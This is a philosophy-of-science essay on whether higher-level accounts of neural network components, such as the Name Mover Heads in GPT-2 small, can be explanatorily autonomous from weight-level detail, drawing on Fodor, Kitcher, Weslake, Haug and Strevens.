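# Explanatory autonomy of higher-level accounts of neural network components

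## Neural networks, their parts and distributed representations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers design a training procedure to set the weights rather than setting them by hand. The procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well, for example predicting the next word of a text. Nobody has written down the steps by which the trained network does this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the network, usually by singling out a part and assigning it a role.

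In a much-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word of the text to another. It named three of them Name Mover Heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads pick out an earlier name and copy it to the output, while other heads detect that "John" has already occurred twice and steer the Name Mover Heads away from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists the heads under the same roles.

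It is possible to know that a head copies names without knowing how it does so. The head consists of four matrices of weights, and the explanation includes none of them. A higher-level explanation, like this one, cites parts and their roles without describing how the underlying weights and activations produce those roles. Two papers supply some of the missing detail. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) worked from the weights and classified all three Name Movers as name copiers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) analyzed the weights of one of them, head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), and traced how a signal from an earlier head suppresses its attention to certain names, though it found no piece of the head specific to "Mary". Wang and colleagues published their explanation without most of this detail. What justified stopping there,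 and whether it made their explanation worse, depend partly on what the parts of a network are like.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The simplest part is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer is a group of units that process the same input in parallel and pass their results on.

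GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as a code for the token. Each layer then "reads" from the stream by applying a linear transformation, computes a result, and "writes" by adding that result back in. Layers of attention heads alternate with layers of neurons (MLP layers, for multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

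An attention head moves information between positions. Leaving aside some scaling, its output at position *i* is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. Two of the head's matrices fix the attention shares. The other two, W_V and W_O, fix what the head takes from the attended position and what it adds to the stream at its own. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, and Wang and colleagues made use of this when they tested the copying on its own. They took the vector at a name's position, applied W_O W_V as though the head attended only there, and looked at which tokens would score highest. For each of the Name Movers the original name was among the top five in more than 95 percent of samples, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

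The model's components communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likens it to a wide radio band with room for millions of nearly interference-free channels. Because each component's output is added to the stream, it can affect any downstream component, not only those in the next layer, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. The architecture therefore does not isolate heads from one another. Two heads may still have no effect on each other, since each works with only a small part of the stream (often 64 or 128 dimensions) and they can write to parts that do not overlap. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether two given heads interact.

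### Ablation and patching

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, test the hypothesis, and revise the parts or the hypothesis if it fails. Most tests are interventions, where researchers change something inside the network while it runs and observe the effect on the output.

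Ablation disables a part of a network. The crude way is to set the part's output to zero, but this can disturb more than the experimenter intended because later parts may depend on the output's usual value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the information that there is a name but removes which name it is. They measured the effect by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. When they ablated all the Name Movers together, they were surprised that it fell by only 5 percent. That figure alone might have suggested that the Name Movers hardly matter, but other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. An ablation result therefore depends on both what the ablated part was doing and how the rest of the network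 responds to the damage.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run of the model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate this with capital cities. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". In a third run, the experimenter repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If "Paris" becomes markedly more likely, that component carries information that the model uses to answer.

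How much we can learn from a patch depends on how much it replaces. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the Mary-and-John task in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Early in training, these models wrongly prefer the repeated name. In a model with 160 million parameters, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in three of the layers, with the stream from a sentence that had a different name there. At the early stage, the patch raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, correcting the model's preference. In the fully trained model, the same patch lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of matching size had almost the same effects. Something at that position evidently hurts the early model's performance but helps the fully trained model's. But because the patch replaced the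 whole vector, it cannot show whether the harmful information concerned the repetition, the identity of the name or something else, as Dahiya and Blondin note. In a narrower experiment, they selected a set of heads, changed only the name that those heads took from the first "John", and found that the heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name. On that evidence they call them copying heads.

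Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a part changes the output, the part is relevant, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same change. The choice of task also affects how a part is described. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, in the larger GPT-2 medium, part of the name-copying procedure belongs to a more general one for copying from a list of options. "Copies names" may accurately describe what a head does on sentences about Mary and John and still be too narrow a description of the head.

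### Candidate components

Engineers build neurons, heads and layers into a network, and these are the obvious parts to assign roles to. A circuit is a larger unit, a connected subset of the network's parts that is responsible for some behaviour, such as the 26 heads above. "Component" can refer to anything that researchers single out in this way. A component need not be a module, which must also have a stable boundary with the rest of the network.

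The parts built into a network, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, have proved awkward units of analysis. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that finds the same in attention heads, and other work suggesting that layers are too coarse a division and that some representations span several of them. Many researchers therefore study directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, or across the entries of the residual stream, and it can be present more or less strongly. A subspace is the set of all patterns one can make by combining several directions. Directions and subspaces are not built in, so researchers must find them, and they get different sets when they change the settings of their methods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic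 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that this is always a defect, because it is an open question whether a network has one true decomposition. They hold that the best decomposition depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. Biologists, for example, explain a neuron's firing by its ion channels, but treat the same firing as a simple activity when they study a brain circuit.

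Williams and colleagues also note that the common term "feature" is ambiguous. It sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, and sometimes to the thing inside the network that encodes the property. Philosophers call the property the content of the representation and the thing that encodes it the vehicle. The simplest convention is to reserve "feature" for the content and to call the vehicle a neuron, a direction or a subspace, depending on which it is. One can then ask how many neurons encode a given feature, and how many features a given neuron helps to encode.

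### Local and distributed encoding

The answers can differ greatly between networks that do the same job. For example, a layer of four neurons might have to register which one of four animals is in a picture. The table gives the activations of neurons 1 to 4, in order, under two possible codes.

| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
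| Horse | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Owl | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

Under the local code, each animal has its own neuron. If an experimenter sets neuron 1 to zero, the layer no longer registers cats but still registers the other three animals as before. This ablation supports the statement "Neuron 1 encodes cats", which is true and useful for this layer.

In the distributed code, no neuron is dedicated to a single animal. Neuron 1, for example, is positive for cats and owls and negative for dogs and horses. Suppose that a later part of the network identifies the animal by multiplying the four activations entry by entry with each animal's pattern, adding up the products, and choosing the animal with the highest total. For a picture of a cat, "cat" scores 4 and the nearest rival scores 0. If neuron 1 is set to zero, "cat" scores 3 and "dog" rises to 1. For every animal, the lead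 over the nearest rival shrinks from 4 to 2. The network still identifies every picture correctly, so an experimenter who counted only right answers would conclude that neuron 1 does nothing.

Setting neuron 3 to zero instead has an equally mild effect. But with neurons 1 and 3 both at zero, cats and dogs produce identical activations, and so do horses and owls. How much neuron 3 matters depends on whether neuron 1 is working. The direction (+1, +1, −1, −1) in this layer still encodes cats, but it involves all four neurons, as does the direction for every other animal.

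A distributed representation is an encoding in which each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps encode many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Researchers of that period disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, which they called graceful degradation. Neuroscientists called the opposite picture the "grandmother cell", a neuron that would fire only at the thought of one's grandmother. Millière and Buckner report that the field has largely abandoned that picture in favour of the distributed one. They conclude that ablation, or disabling a unit, disturbs much more in a distributed system than the function the experimenter had in mind. The example above has as many neurons as animals, but real networks seem to store more features than they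 have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, which causes some interference between the features.

Interpretability researchers divide their work much as other scientists do. Some study how the heads of a circuit fit together, others study how the weights of a single head implement copying, and few have time for both. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the higher-level sciences leave out lower-level detail for a similar practical reason, because dividing the labour is efficient. He considers this practice compatible with reductionism, roughly the view that higher-level facts are fully explained at lower levels. His argument is about the sciences, and applying it to neural networks requires a further step. If that step is sound, researchers might be justified in treating a head, a circuit or a direction as an autonomous unit and leaving its inner workings to others. It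 is less clear whether they would still be justified under distributed encoding, where the neurons that encode one feature also encode many others.

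## What it means for a higher-level explanation to be autonomous

One could defend Wang and colleagues' explanation, which cites name-copying heads and leaves out their weights, as autonomous, but philosophers of science use that word for at least four different claims. The first is that researchers can work out how the heads fit together without studying the weights, which *Autonomy generalised* calls methodological independence. The second is that "name copier" may not correspond to any category definable in terms of weights. The third is that adding the weights would not improve the explanation, and the fourth is that the explanation is in some respect better than one given in terms of weights. Methodological independence is the easiest of these to establish, but it does not imply any of the others. Geneticists predicted patterns of inheritance for decades before anyone knew the structure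 of DNA, but knowing the chemistry may still have improved their explanations.

### Kinds that physics does not recognize

The claim about kinds comes from Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which argued against the view that every science should in the end reduce to physics. Suppose economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. On the strict account of reduction that Fodor attacked, reducing this law requires a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws" that tie S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂. Because the bridge laws must themselves be laws, P₁ and P₂ have to be natural kinds of physics, the categories that physical laws are about.

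Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the generalization that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include forms of money that nobody has yet used, since a law also applies to cases that could have arisen. He thought it extremely unlikely that such a list would pick out a natural kind of physics. He also expected that psychological kinds would not match neurological kinds, partly because computers might have psychological states without having neurons.

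Fodor concluded that we have special sciences (his term for every science except basic physics) because of how the world is put together, not because of limits on what we can observe. For example, economists who could track every particle would still need the category of money.

This leaves open whether physical detail would improve an economist's explanation. Fodor wrote that the point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws. He also expected those mechanisms to explain exceptions to those laws, such as a lapse in behaviour that has a physiological cause and is of no interest to psychologists. One could accept all his claims about kinds and still hold that adding the mechanism always improves an explanation.

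Explanatory reductionism holds that a higher-level explanation always improves when one adds a lower-level explanation of its parts. An explanatory reductionist can grant that the higher-level explanation is true and useful, and that its kinds do not reduce to lower-level ones. The word "always" makes the thesis controversial, since one clear counterexample would refute it. But we could infer little from that counterexample about other explanations. Even if lower-level detail adds nothing to an explanation in genetics, it might add a good deal to one about attention heads.

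### Pegs and chromosomes

Hilary Putnam offered a possible counterexample in 1975, which Haug retells in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, fits through a square hole in a board that is one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. The geometrical explanation is that the peg's side is shorter than the side of the square hole, while the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is longer than the diameter of the round one. A physicist could instead describe the peg and the board particle by particle. Putnam held that such a description conceals the structure that matters, and that the geometrical explanation would be correct whatever the peg was made of, as long as it was rigid.

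Kitcher's *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences* (1984) makes a similar case from genetics. Chromosomes come in matched pairs, and each sperm or egg receives one member of each pair. Suppose an organism carries two versions of a gene, A and a, on one pair, and two versions of another gene, B and b, on a different pair. The combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab are normally equally common in its sperm or eggs, a pattern called independent assortment. The explanation is given in terms of meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs. The members of each pair line up together and then separate into different cells, and how one pair separates does not affect how another does. The probability of receiving both A and B is therefore ½ × ½ = ¼, as it is for each of the other three combinations.

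The calculation does not depend on what chromosomes are made of. Kitcher uses the term PS-process (for pair separation) for any process in which paired things move apart and one member of each pair goes to each descendant. Many kinds of bond could hold the pairs together, and the force that separates them could be electromagnetic, nuclear or even gravitational. A chemist might derive the result for a particular organism from the movements of its molecules. In Kitcher's view, this derivation would leave out the important facts that meiosis is a PS-process and that any PS-process would give similar results.

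Kitcher expected reductionists to reply that a more powerful mind than ours would see the pattern in the molecular details. He answered that PS-processes share no molecular feature that makes them a kind, so the pattern is not in the molecular derivation for even such a mind to find.

Kitcher had another argument that bears more directly on explanatory reductionism. Once we know that chromosome pairs separate independently, we can ask why they do. Part of the answer is that the cell does not steer particular chromosomes towards particular poles of the spindle, a system of threads that forms before the division. We can then ask how the spindle forms, and here the answer may start to involve chemistry. Kitcher thinks it is a mistake to treat all these answers together as a better explanation of independent assortment, because what is relevant to explaining a fact may differ from what is relevant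 to explaining the premises used to explain it. Molecular biologists had explained some of the premises of classical genetics, for example why people with a certain mutant gene have sickle-shaped blood cells. Kitcher calls this an explanatory extension of the older theory, and he denies that extending an explanation necessarily improves it.

Whether lower-level detail is relevant depends partly on how narrowly one takes the question. The spindle's chemistry does look like a digression if someone wants to know why the four combinations are equally common, but not if they want to understand how inheritance works. Lower-level detail also becomes relevant when the regularity breaks down. Kitcher mentions the t-allele, a gene variant in house mice that gets into 95 percent of the sperm of males with one copy, instead of the expected half. The fact that chromosomes separate in pairs cannot explain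 the excess, since it is equally true of ordinary genes. Kitcher's example of the four combinations is a good one against the claim that lower-level detail always improves an explanation, but it concerns a question he chose and a case in which the regularity holds.

### Better in some respect

A more modest claim is that higher-level explanations are better in at least one way. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, calls this claim "autonomy". He uses "explanatory depth" for the measures by which one explanation can be more valuable than another. Autonomy holds if sciences other than fundamental physics provide deeper explanations than fundamental physics does along at least one dimension of depth, and that dimension is salient in some contexts. He calls the opposing view fundamentalism. Autonomy in this sense can hold even if physics can explain everything.

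Weslake illustrates the claim with a gas in a cylinder. Someone pulls back the piston while a heat source keeps the temperature constant, and the pressure falls. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, explains the new pressure. With the temperature and the amount of gas fixed, doubling the volume halves the pressure. One could instead record the position and momentum of each of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules, follow every collision, and add up the momentum that the molecules transfer to the walls.

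Weslake argues that the gas-law explanation has an advantage over the microscopic one because it applies to more possible systems. It covers every case that the microscopic explanation covers, and also all the other arrangements of molecules that would have given the same pressure. Weslake calls this property abstraction, and Haug calls it generality. Haug's name is less ambiguous, because leaving out detail does not always make an explanation apply to more cases. Weslake denies that the gas law also provides information that the microscopic explanation lacks about how the pressure would have differed if the volume or temperature had, because the fundamental laws already settle what would have happened under any physically possible change.

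On other measures the microscopic explanation is deeper. Its laws hold under more conditions and can be used to answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Weslake regards this as a trade-off that different sciences make differently. An explanation can be autonomous in his sense and still gain in other ways from lower-level detail, so his definition does not contradict explanatory reductionism. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation*, report that it has gradually become orthodox to hold that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. A reductionist could accept this too, provided that the best explanation combines a higher-level one with an explanation of its parts.

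### Doubts about multiple realizability

All of these arguments draw on multiple realizability, the idea that physically different things can have the same higher-level property. Money can be paper or shells, and a rigid peg can be wood or steel. Weslake also expects the higher-level explanation to be more general whenever its variables depend on the physical ones and are multiply realizable by them.

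Haug discusses two objections, which he associates with Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis. The simpler is local reduction. Even if rigid pegs in general share no microscopic structure, steel pegs may, and an explanation of why a particular steel peg sticks could cite that structure. This objection is especially awkward for interpretability researchers because they often want to explain a single trained model. Even if another model copies names quite differently, they could still identify name copying in GPT-2 small with a property of its weights.

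The other way is to accept the long list and define D as the property of having any one of the microscopic structures that a 15/16-inch square peg could have. D then applies to exactly the same pegs as "15/16-inch square peg", so an explanation that cites D is as general as Putnam's.

Fodor had already argued that such lists are not natural kinds. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat, but it does not seem to be a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. Fodor admitted that others could reject this view, but they would need a new account of what a natural kind is. Weslake replies instead that the ideal gas law would hold whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics, so it covers even some physically impossible systems. A list of the physically possible arrangements leaves those out.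 But he concedes that some higher-level explanations have no such extra reach. In those cases, he thinks the higher-level explanation and the list explain equally well, and that we prefer the shorter one for some other reason.

In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro summarize their 2016 book, saying that naturally occurring cases of multiple realization are relatively rare. They add that the cases philosophers cite would not generalize. Even if money is multiply realized and mental processes are abstract computations that could run on anything, the weather and the movements of rock are clearly not computations, and we have sciences of those as well. They hold that a science is justified if it provides causal explanations, which identify what makes a difference to the outcome. Since they do not require these explanations to be irreducible, their view supports having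 many sciences without implying that lower-level detail would not improve the explanations those sciences give.

The argument from multiple realizability suits neural networks better than the weather, because neural networks compute. But the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a doubtful example of multiple realization. Although their weights differ, every attention head in the model applies the same formula to its inputs, so one might say that the three do the same thing in the same way with different numbers. Anyone basing the autonomy of "name copier" on multiple realizability would have to show that the differences between the heads amount to different ways of copying, and would still have to answer the objection that a list of those ways could replace the term.

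### Relevance

Haug (2010), in *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance, or Why Do the Special Sciences Exist?*, argues that higher-level explanations would still be autonomous even if the objections from local reduction and the long list defeated the argument from multiple realizability. Some philosophers had responded to those objections by saying that we need the special sciences because human cognitive limits keep us from coping with the physics. Haug thinks this concedes too much. In his view, some higher-level explanations are better because they leave out what is irrelevant, and whether something is irrelevant does not depend on who is asking for the explanation.

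In an example from his later paper, someone shouts the word "shatter" so loudly that a wine glass breaks. The pitch and intensity of the sound explain why the glass breaks. An explanation that also mentioned what the word means would be worse, because the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

An explanation can leave out irrelevant features without applying to any more cases. For example, "has a hue" and "has a colour" apply to exactly the same things. But specifying a colour requires its hue, saturation and brightness, while specifying a hue leaves out the last two.

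Haug applies this to the peg. The geometrical explanation needs three quantities: the side of the square, the diameter of the circle, and the stiffness of the materials. A microscopic description adds others, including the nature of the components, the bonds between them, and the angles of those bonds. The property D includes these too, since each entry on the list specifies them. D is as general as "15/16-inch square peg", but it still includes facts that have no bearing on whether the peg fits. So does a local reduction that deals only with steel. These facts would be irrelevant even to a mind with enough memory to take in the whole of D.

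This is a better argument than the one from multiple realizability, because the length of the list no longer matters. But it requires some way to tell that the microscopic quantities are irrelevant. The obvious test is to vary them and see whether the peg still sticks, which looks like multiple realizability again. Haug answers that people can discover and confirm that such pegs do not fit through such holes without knowing anything about their microstructure. That is true, but it establishes only methodological independence, which a reductionist will accept. The reductionist can also point out that the bonds make the peg stiff, and that its stiffness is part of the explanation.

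A restricted version of Haug's claim is easier to defend. Given the peg's size, shape and stiffness, the bonds make no further difference to whether it fits. This gives a reason to leave the bonds out of the answer to Putnam's question, while still allowing them to explain the stiffness. It also means that not every omission can be defended this way. Robertson and Wilson note that one can make a description coarser just by dropping decimal places, and learn nothing from it.

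### Intellectual and practical autonomy

Kitcher and Haug both defend a form of intellectual autonomy, the claim that adding lower-level detail would not improve a higher-level explanation. Strevens grants the higher-level sciences practical autonomy, meaning that they may leave out lower-level detail because dividing the work is efficient, even if the detail would improve the explanation. In 1922 the geneticist H. J. Muller asked whether geneticists would have to become chemists and physicists as well, and said that he hoped so. Even if Muller was right that chemistry would improve geneticists' explanations, they could still leave the chemistry to chemists, because both groups would get more done that way.

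Practical autonomy also differs from methodological independence. Geneticists' methods allow them to work without chemistry, but this does not show that they are justified in doing so. The justification depends on human limits, since scientists with unlimited time and training would not need to divide their work. Haug's complaint about appeals to human limits does not apply here, because claiming only practical autonomy does not involve claiming that the higher-level explanation is objectively better.

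The two kinds of autonomy differ in whether an explanation improves once someone else has supplied the missing detail. For example, adding the later analysis of head 9.6's weights improves Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the model chose "Mary" if that explanation has only practical autonomy, but not if it has intellectual autonomy. In the practical case, Wang and colleagues were still justified in omitting the analysis in 2022 because that work could reasonably be left to someone else. Practical autonomy is easier to establish because it does not require showing that the weights are irrelevant. But it does require that the work can be divided, so that one researcher can correctly say what a head contributes to the circuit before another has found out how its weights do it.

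## Black-boxing as a division of labour

We need a theory of what an explanation should include to judge whether researchers left out something that would have improved theirs. In *Depth* (2008), Strevens proposes the kairetic account, on which an explanation should give the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome necessary, or at least highly probable. Scientists lose nothing by omitting details that such a story doesn't need. Strevens thinks they also omit some details that do belong in it, for practical reasons.

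### From a causal model to the difference-makers

The procedure starts from a causal model of an event, which is a set of true statements from which one can derive that the event occurred. The derivation has to follow part of the process that produced the event. One can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the prediction is not a causal model because the barometer did nothing to produce the storm.

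Suppose a child throws a red ball through a window. The ball weighs half a kilogram and travels at 20 metres per second, which gives it 100 joules of energy, and this window breaks whenever a ball hits it with more than 50. An explanation of the break can leave out the ball's colour and the moon's slight pull on it, because one can still derive that the window broke. It cannot just leave out the mass and speed, since a very light or slow ball would have bounced off, but it can replace them with the weaker statement that the ball had more than 50 joules of energy. Any weaker statement would not guarantee the break. So the ball's having more than 50 joules made a difference to whether the window broke, while its colour and precise speed did not.

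A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three standards for how far to take this trimming. Generality depends on how many possible systems the model would be true of. Accuracy is how closely what the model entails matches what happened, and Strevens allows a model to lose some accuracy if it gains enough generality. Cohesion requires the systems a model covers to produce the outcome in causally similar ways, with no gaps between one way and the next. A model that covered both hard throws and loud noises, because either can break a window, would be more general but not cohesive. Strevens calls the model that best meets the three standards together an explanatory kernel, and holds that it contains only difference-makers.

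He explains a regularity with the same mechanism that explains its instances. To explain why hard-thrown balls break windows, one takes the explanation of a single case and removes the conditions peculiar to that case. By this rule, an explanation of why GPT-2 small completes one sentence with "Mary" should cite the same mechanism as an explanation of why it completes such sentences correctly in general.

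The reviewers object that Strevens does not say how to measure the three standards or how to trade one against another. This is a problem whenever two models differ in cohesion and nobody can say by how much. The reviewers also object that his standards might count against his own theory, since a rival theory of explanation could be more general and only slightly less accurate. This objection is less serious, because the standards apply to causal models of events, and a theory of explanation is not one.

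On this account, more detail does not in itself make an explanation better. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, counts the account among the theories on which some higher-level explanations are objectively superior. In the window example, an explanation that described every molecule of the ball would be worse than the one that cites the ball's energy. This is compatible with explanatory reductionism, provided that the reductionist's added lower-level explanation also leaves out whatever makes no difference.

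### Abstraction and black boxes

Abstraction removes detail that makes no difference to what one is explaining, whereas black-boxing describes a part by what it does and leaves out how it does it, even though that detail does make a difference.

A toy attention head illustrates both. Let the vector (1, 0) stand for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", and let the two entries of the head's output be the scores that it adds to "Mary" and "John". The head multiplies the vector at the attended position by a matrix W, which combines W_O and W_V:

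| | Attending to "Mary" | Attending to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the score for "Mary" | w₁₁ = 3.2 | w₁₂ = 0.4 |
| Added to the score for "John" | w₂₁ = −0.1 | w₂₂ = 2.7 |

The head favours whichever name it attends to. It would still do so if 3.2 were 3.1, or if 0.4 were 0.6, because this only requires that w₁₁ is greater than w₂₁ and w₂₂ is greater than w₁₂. A researcher who replaces the four numbers with these two inequalities is abstracting. The resulting explanation still describes how the head works, which is by multiplying a vector by a matrix that satisfies the inequalities.

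A researcher who writes only "this head copies the name it attends to" treats the head as a black box. The description also omits the inequalities, which make a difference because if either failed, the head would favour the wrong name in one of the two cases. The same description would be true of a component that looked names up in a list.

Black-boxing is not just a more extreme form of abstraction, because the derivation it leaves no longer follows the process inside the head. The derivation seems to survive without the inequalities only in the sense that, if the head attends to "Mary" and copies what it attends to, the score for "Mary" still rises. The kairetic account also gives a reason to stop before this point, because multiplying by a matrix and searching a list are causally unlike, so a model that covers both is not cohesive. Strevens leaves open how unlike two processes must be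 for a model of both to lack cohesion, so the boundary between abstracting and black-boxing is vague. In the later *Why High-Level Explanations Exist*, Strevens (2024) uses "abstraction" in a wider sense and mentions black-boxing as one of its several uses. The narrow sense is more useful here, because only the removal of detail that makes no difference gives a reason to think that an explanation is complete without it.

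Whether one may black-box a part also depends on what one wants to explain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the ideal gas law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it merely describes their expansion. Similarly, calling the head a name copier can help explain why GPT-2 small chose "Mary", but it does not explain why the head copies names. Researchers who study a circuit can therefore treat the head as a black box, while those who study the head have to look inside it. The second group may in turn black-box the matrix multiplication and ignore the electronics that carry it out. Strevens uses "high" and "low" in a similarly relative way, so that the position of one rabbit is a low-level fact in population ecology but not in statistical physics.

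### The argument from divided labour

Kitcher's (1990) *The Division of Cognitive Labor* discusses cases where what is rational for each scientist differs from what is rational for the community. Each scientist has a reason to work on the better supported of two rival theories, but the community may do better if a minority works on the other, in case the favoured theory turns out to be false. The two groups compete, and at most one of them needs to succeed.

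In *Special-Science Autonomy and the Division of Labor* (2016), a chapter in a volume on Kitcher's work, Strevens uses this theme against Kitcher's antireductionism. Here the groups are working on different parts of one explanation, so their results eventually have to fit together. The following steps reconstruct the argument, taking the second from the kairetic account:

1. The higher-level sciences systematically leave out how lower-level processes implement what they describe.
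2. Some of the omitted detail makes a difference to the outcome, so an explanation that included it would be better.
3. Scientists still have a good practical reason to omit it, because they achieve more together when different groups work at different levels.
4. If this reason is enough to account for the omission, then the omission is no evidence that the detail would add nothing.
5. The higher-level sciences can therefore be autonomous in practice even if explanatory reductionism is true.

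The practical motive matters because of step 4. Geneticists' practice of ignoring chemistry would count against reductionism if they had found chemistry irrelevant, but not if nobody has time to master both subjects. A circuit with 26 heads poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If researchers had to work out how the weights of every head operate before describing how the heads fit together, they would need to finish 26 projects first. Treating the heads as black boxes lets them study the circuit and the individual heads at the same time.

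The conclusion is only that practical autonomy and reductionism are compatible. According to Brains, Strevens also argues in *The Philosophy of Philip Kitcher* (2017) that we should prefer this version of reductionism to Kitcher's view. This further claim requires step 2, which an antireductionist will reject. Kitcher's 1984 argument about chromosomes offers a reason to resist step 2, since he held that any process that separates pairs would give similar results, whatever its chemistry. Kitcher replies to his critics in the 2017 volume, and Glackin, reviewing the book, calls the exchanges on autonomy and reduction detailed and productive.

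A defender of the kairetic account could answer that such processes are too unlike one another for a single cohesive model to cover them, so "any process that separates pairs" is itself a black box. Kitcher counts the same breadth as a virtue. The dispute thus depends partly on whether covering causally dissimilar systems makes an explanation better, and the appeal to divided labour cannot settle that. The appeal does show that scientists' habit of ignoring lower levels is poor evidence for intellectual autonomy. Anyone defending intellectual autonomy has to argue about particular explanations, as Kitcher did.

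### Why work at one level can succeed

Dividing work is efficient only if one side can get correct results before the other has finished. In *Why High-Level Explanations Exist*, Strevens asks why this is so often possible. He calls a behaviour semi-detached if higher-level properties make a difference to it and one can predict it accurately from their effects alone. An accurate prediction need not be precise. A model that predicts 300 rabbits next year is accurate if the number is usually about 300, even if it is occasionally far off.

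Semi-detachment is a property of individual behaviours, so the same ecosystem may have some behaviours that are semi-detached and others that are not. It does not depend on what scientists want or believe. If a behaviour is not semi-detached, a model without the low-level detail will neither predict it reliably nor explain it fully. A group may save a lot of time by ignoring the lower level, but its model will still be wrong if the ignored details keep changing the outcome in ways the model does not capture.

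Strevens illustrates the danger with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One small figure, the glider, travels diagonally forever unless it meets something. Another figure of the same size, the R-pentomino, changes for 1,103 generations before it becomes stable. By then it has sent off six gliders and grown to 116 cells. Changing one cell can alter everything that follows, even at the coarsest level of description.

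Population ecology looks as though it should be equally difficult, since a rabbit's survival can depend on exactly where a fox is standing. Yet a simple model of the two populations gets some things right:

dx/dt = Rx − Pxy

dy/dt = Qxy − Sy

Here *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. R sets how fast prey reproduce, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on P and both population sizes. Q sets how fast predators multiply on that food, and S is their death rate. If both populations are steady, x = S/Q and y = R/P. A poison that kills both species equally raises S and lowers R, so the prey increase relative to the predators. Ecologists can predict this without knowing where any animal is.

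The positions matter to each animal, but Strevens argues that their effects on the totals mostly cancel out, as heads and tails do in a long run of coin tosses. He gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this. Many individual events must determine the higher-level behaviour. The probability of each event must depend only on higher-level properties or on fixed features of the system. The events must also be approximately statistically independent, so that knowing one outcome is almost no help in predicting another.

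The last two conditions seem not to hold for animals. Old foxes, for example, die at a higher rate than young ones. But ecologists can use an average death rate if the mix of ages stays constant, and count the age groups separately if it changes. Animals also constantly affect one another. Strevens replies that events can affect one another and still be statistically independent. Two coins that collide in the air may each change how the other lands, yet under a wide range of conditions, seeing how one lands does not help predict how the other will.

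Cancelling out probably could not make an attention head's behaviour semi-detached from its weights. The head's output after a particular sentence comes from one calculation, using weights that training has adjusted to work together, rather than from many nearly independent accidents. Strevens accepts that semi-detachment may have quite different causes in other systems. If a circuit's behaviour is semi-detached from the weights, the reason is probably how the network's parts are organized.

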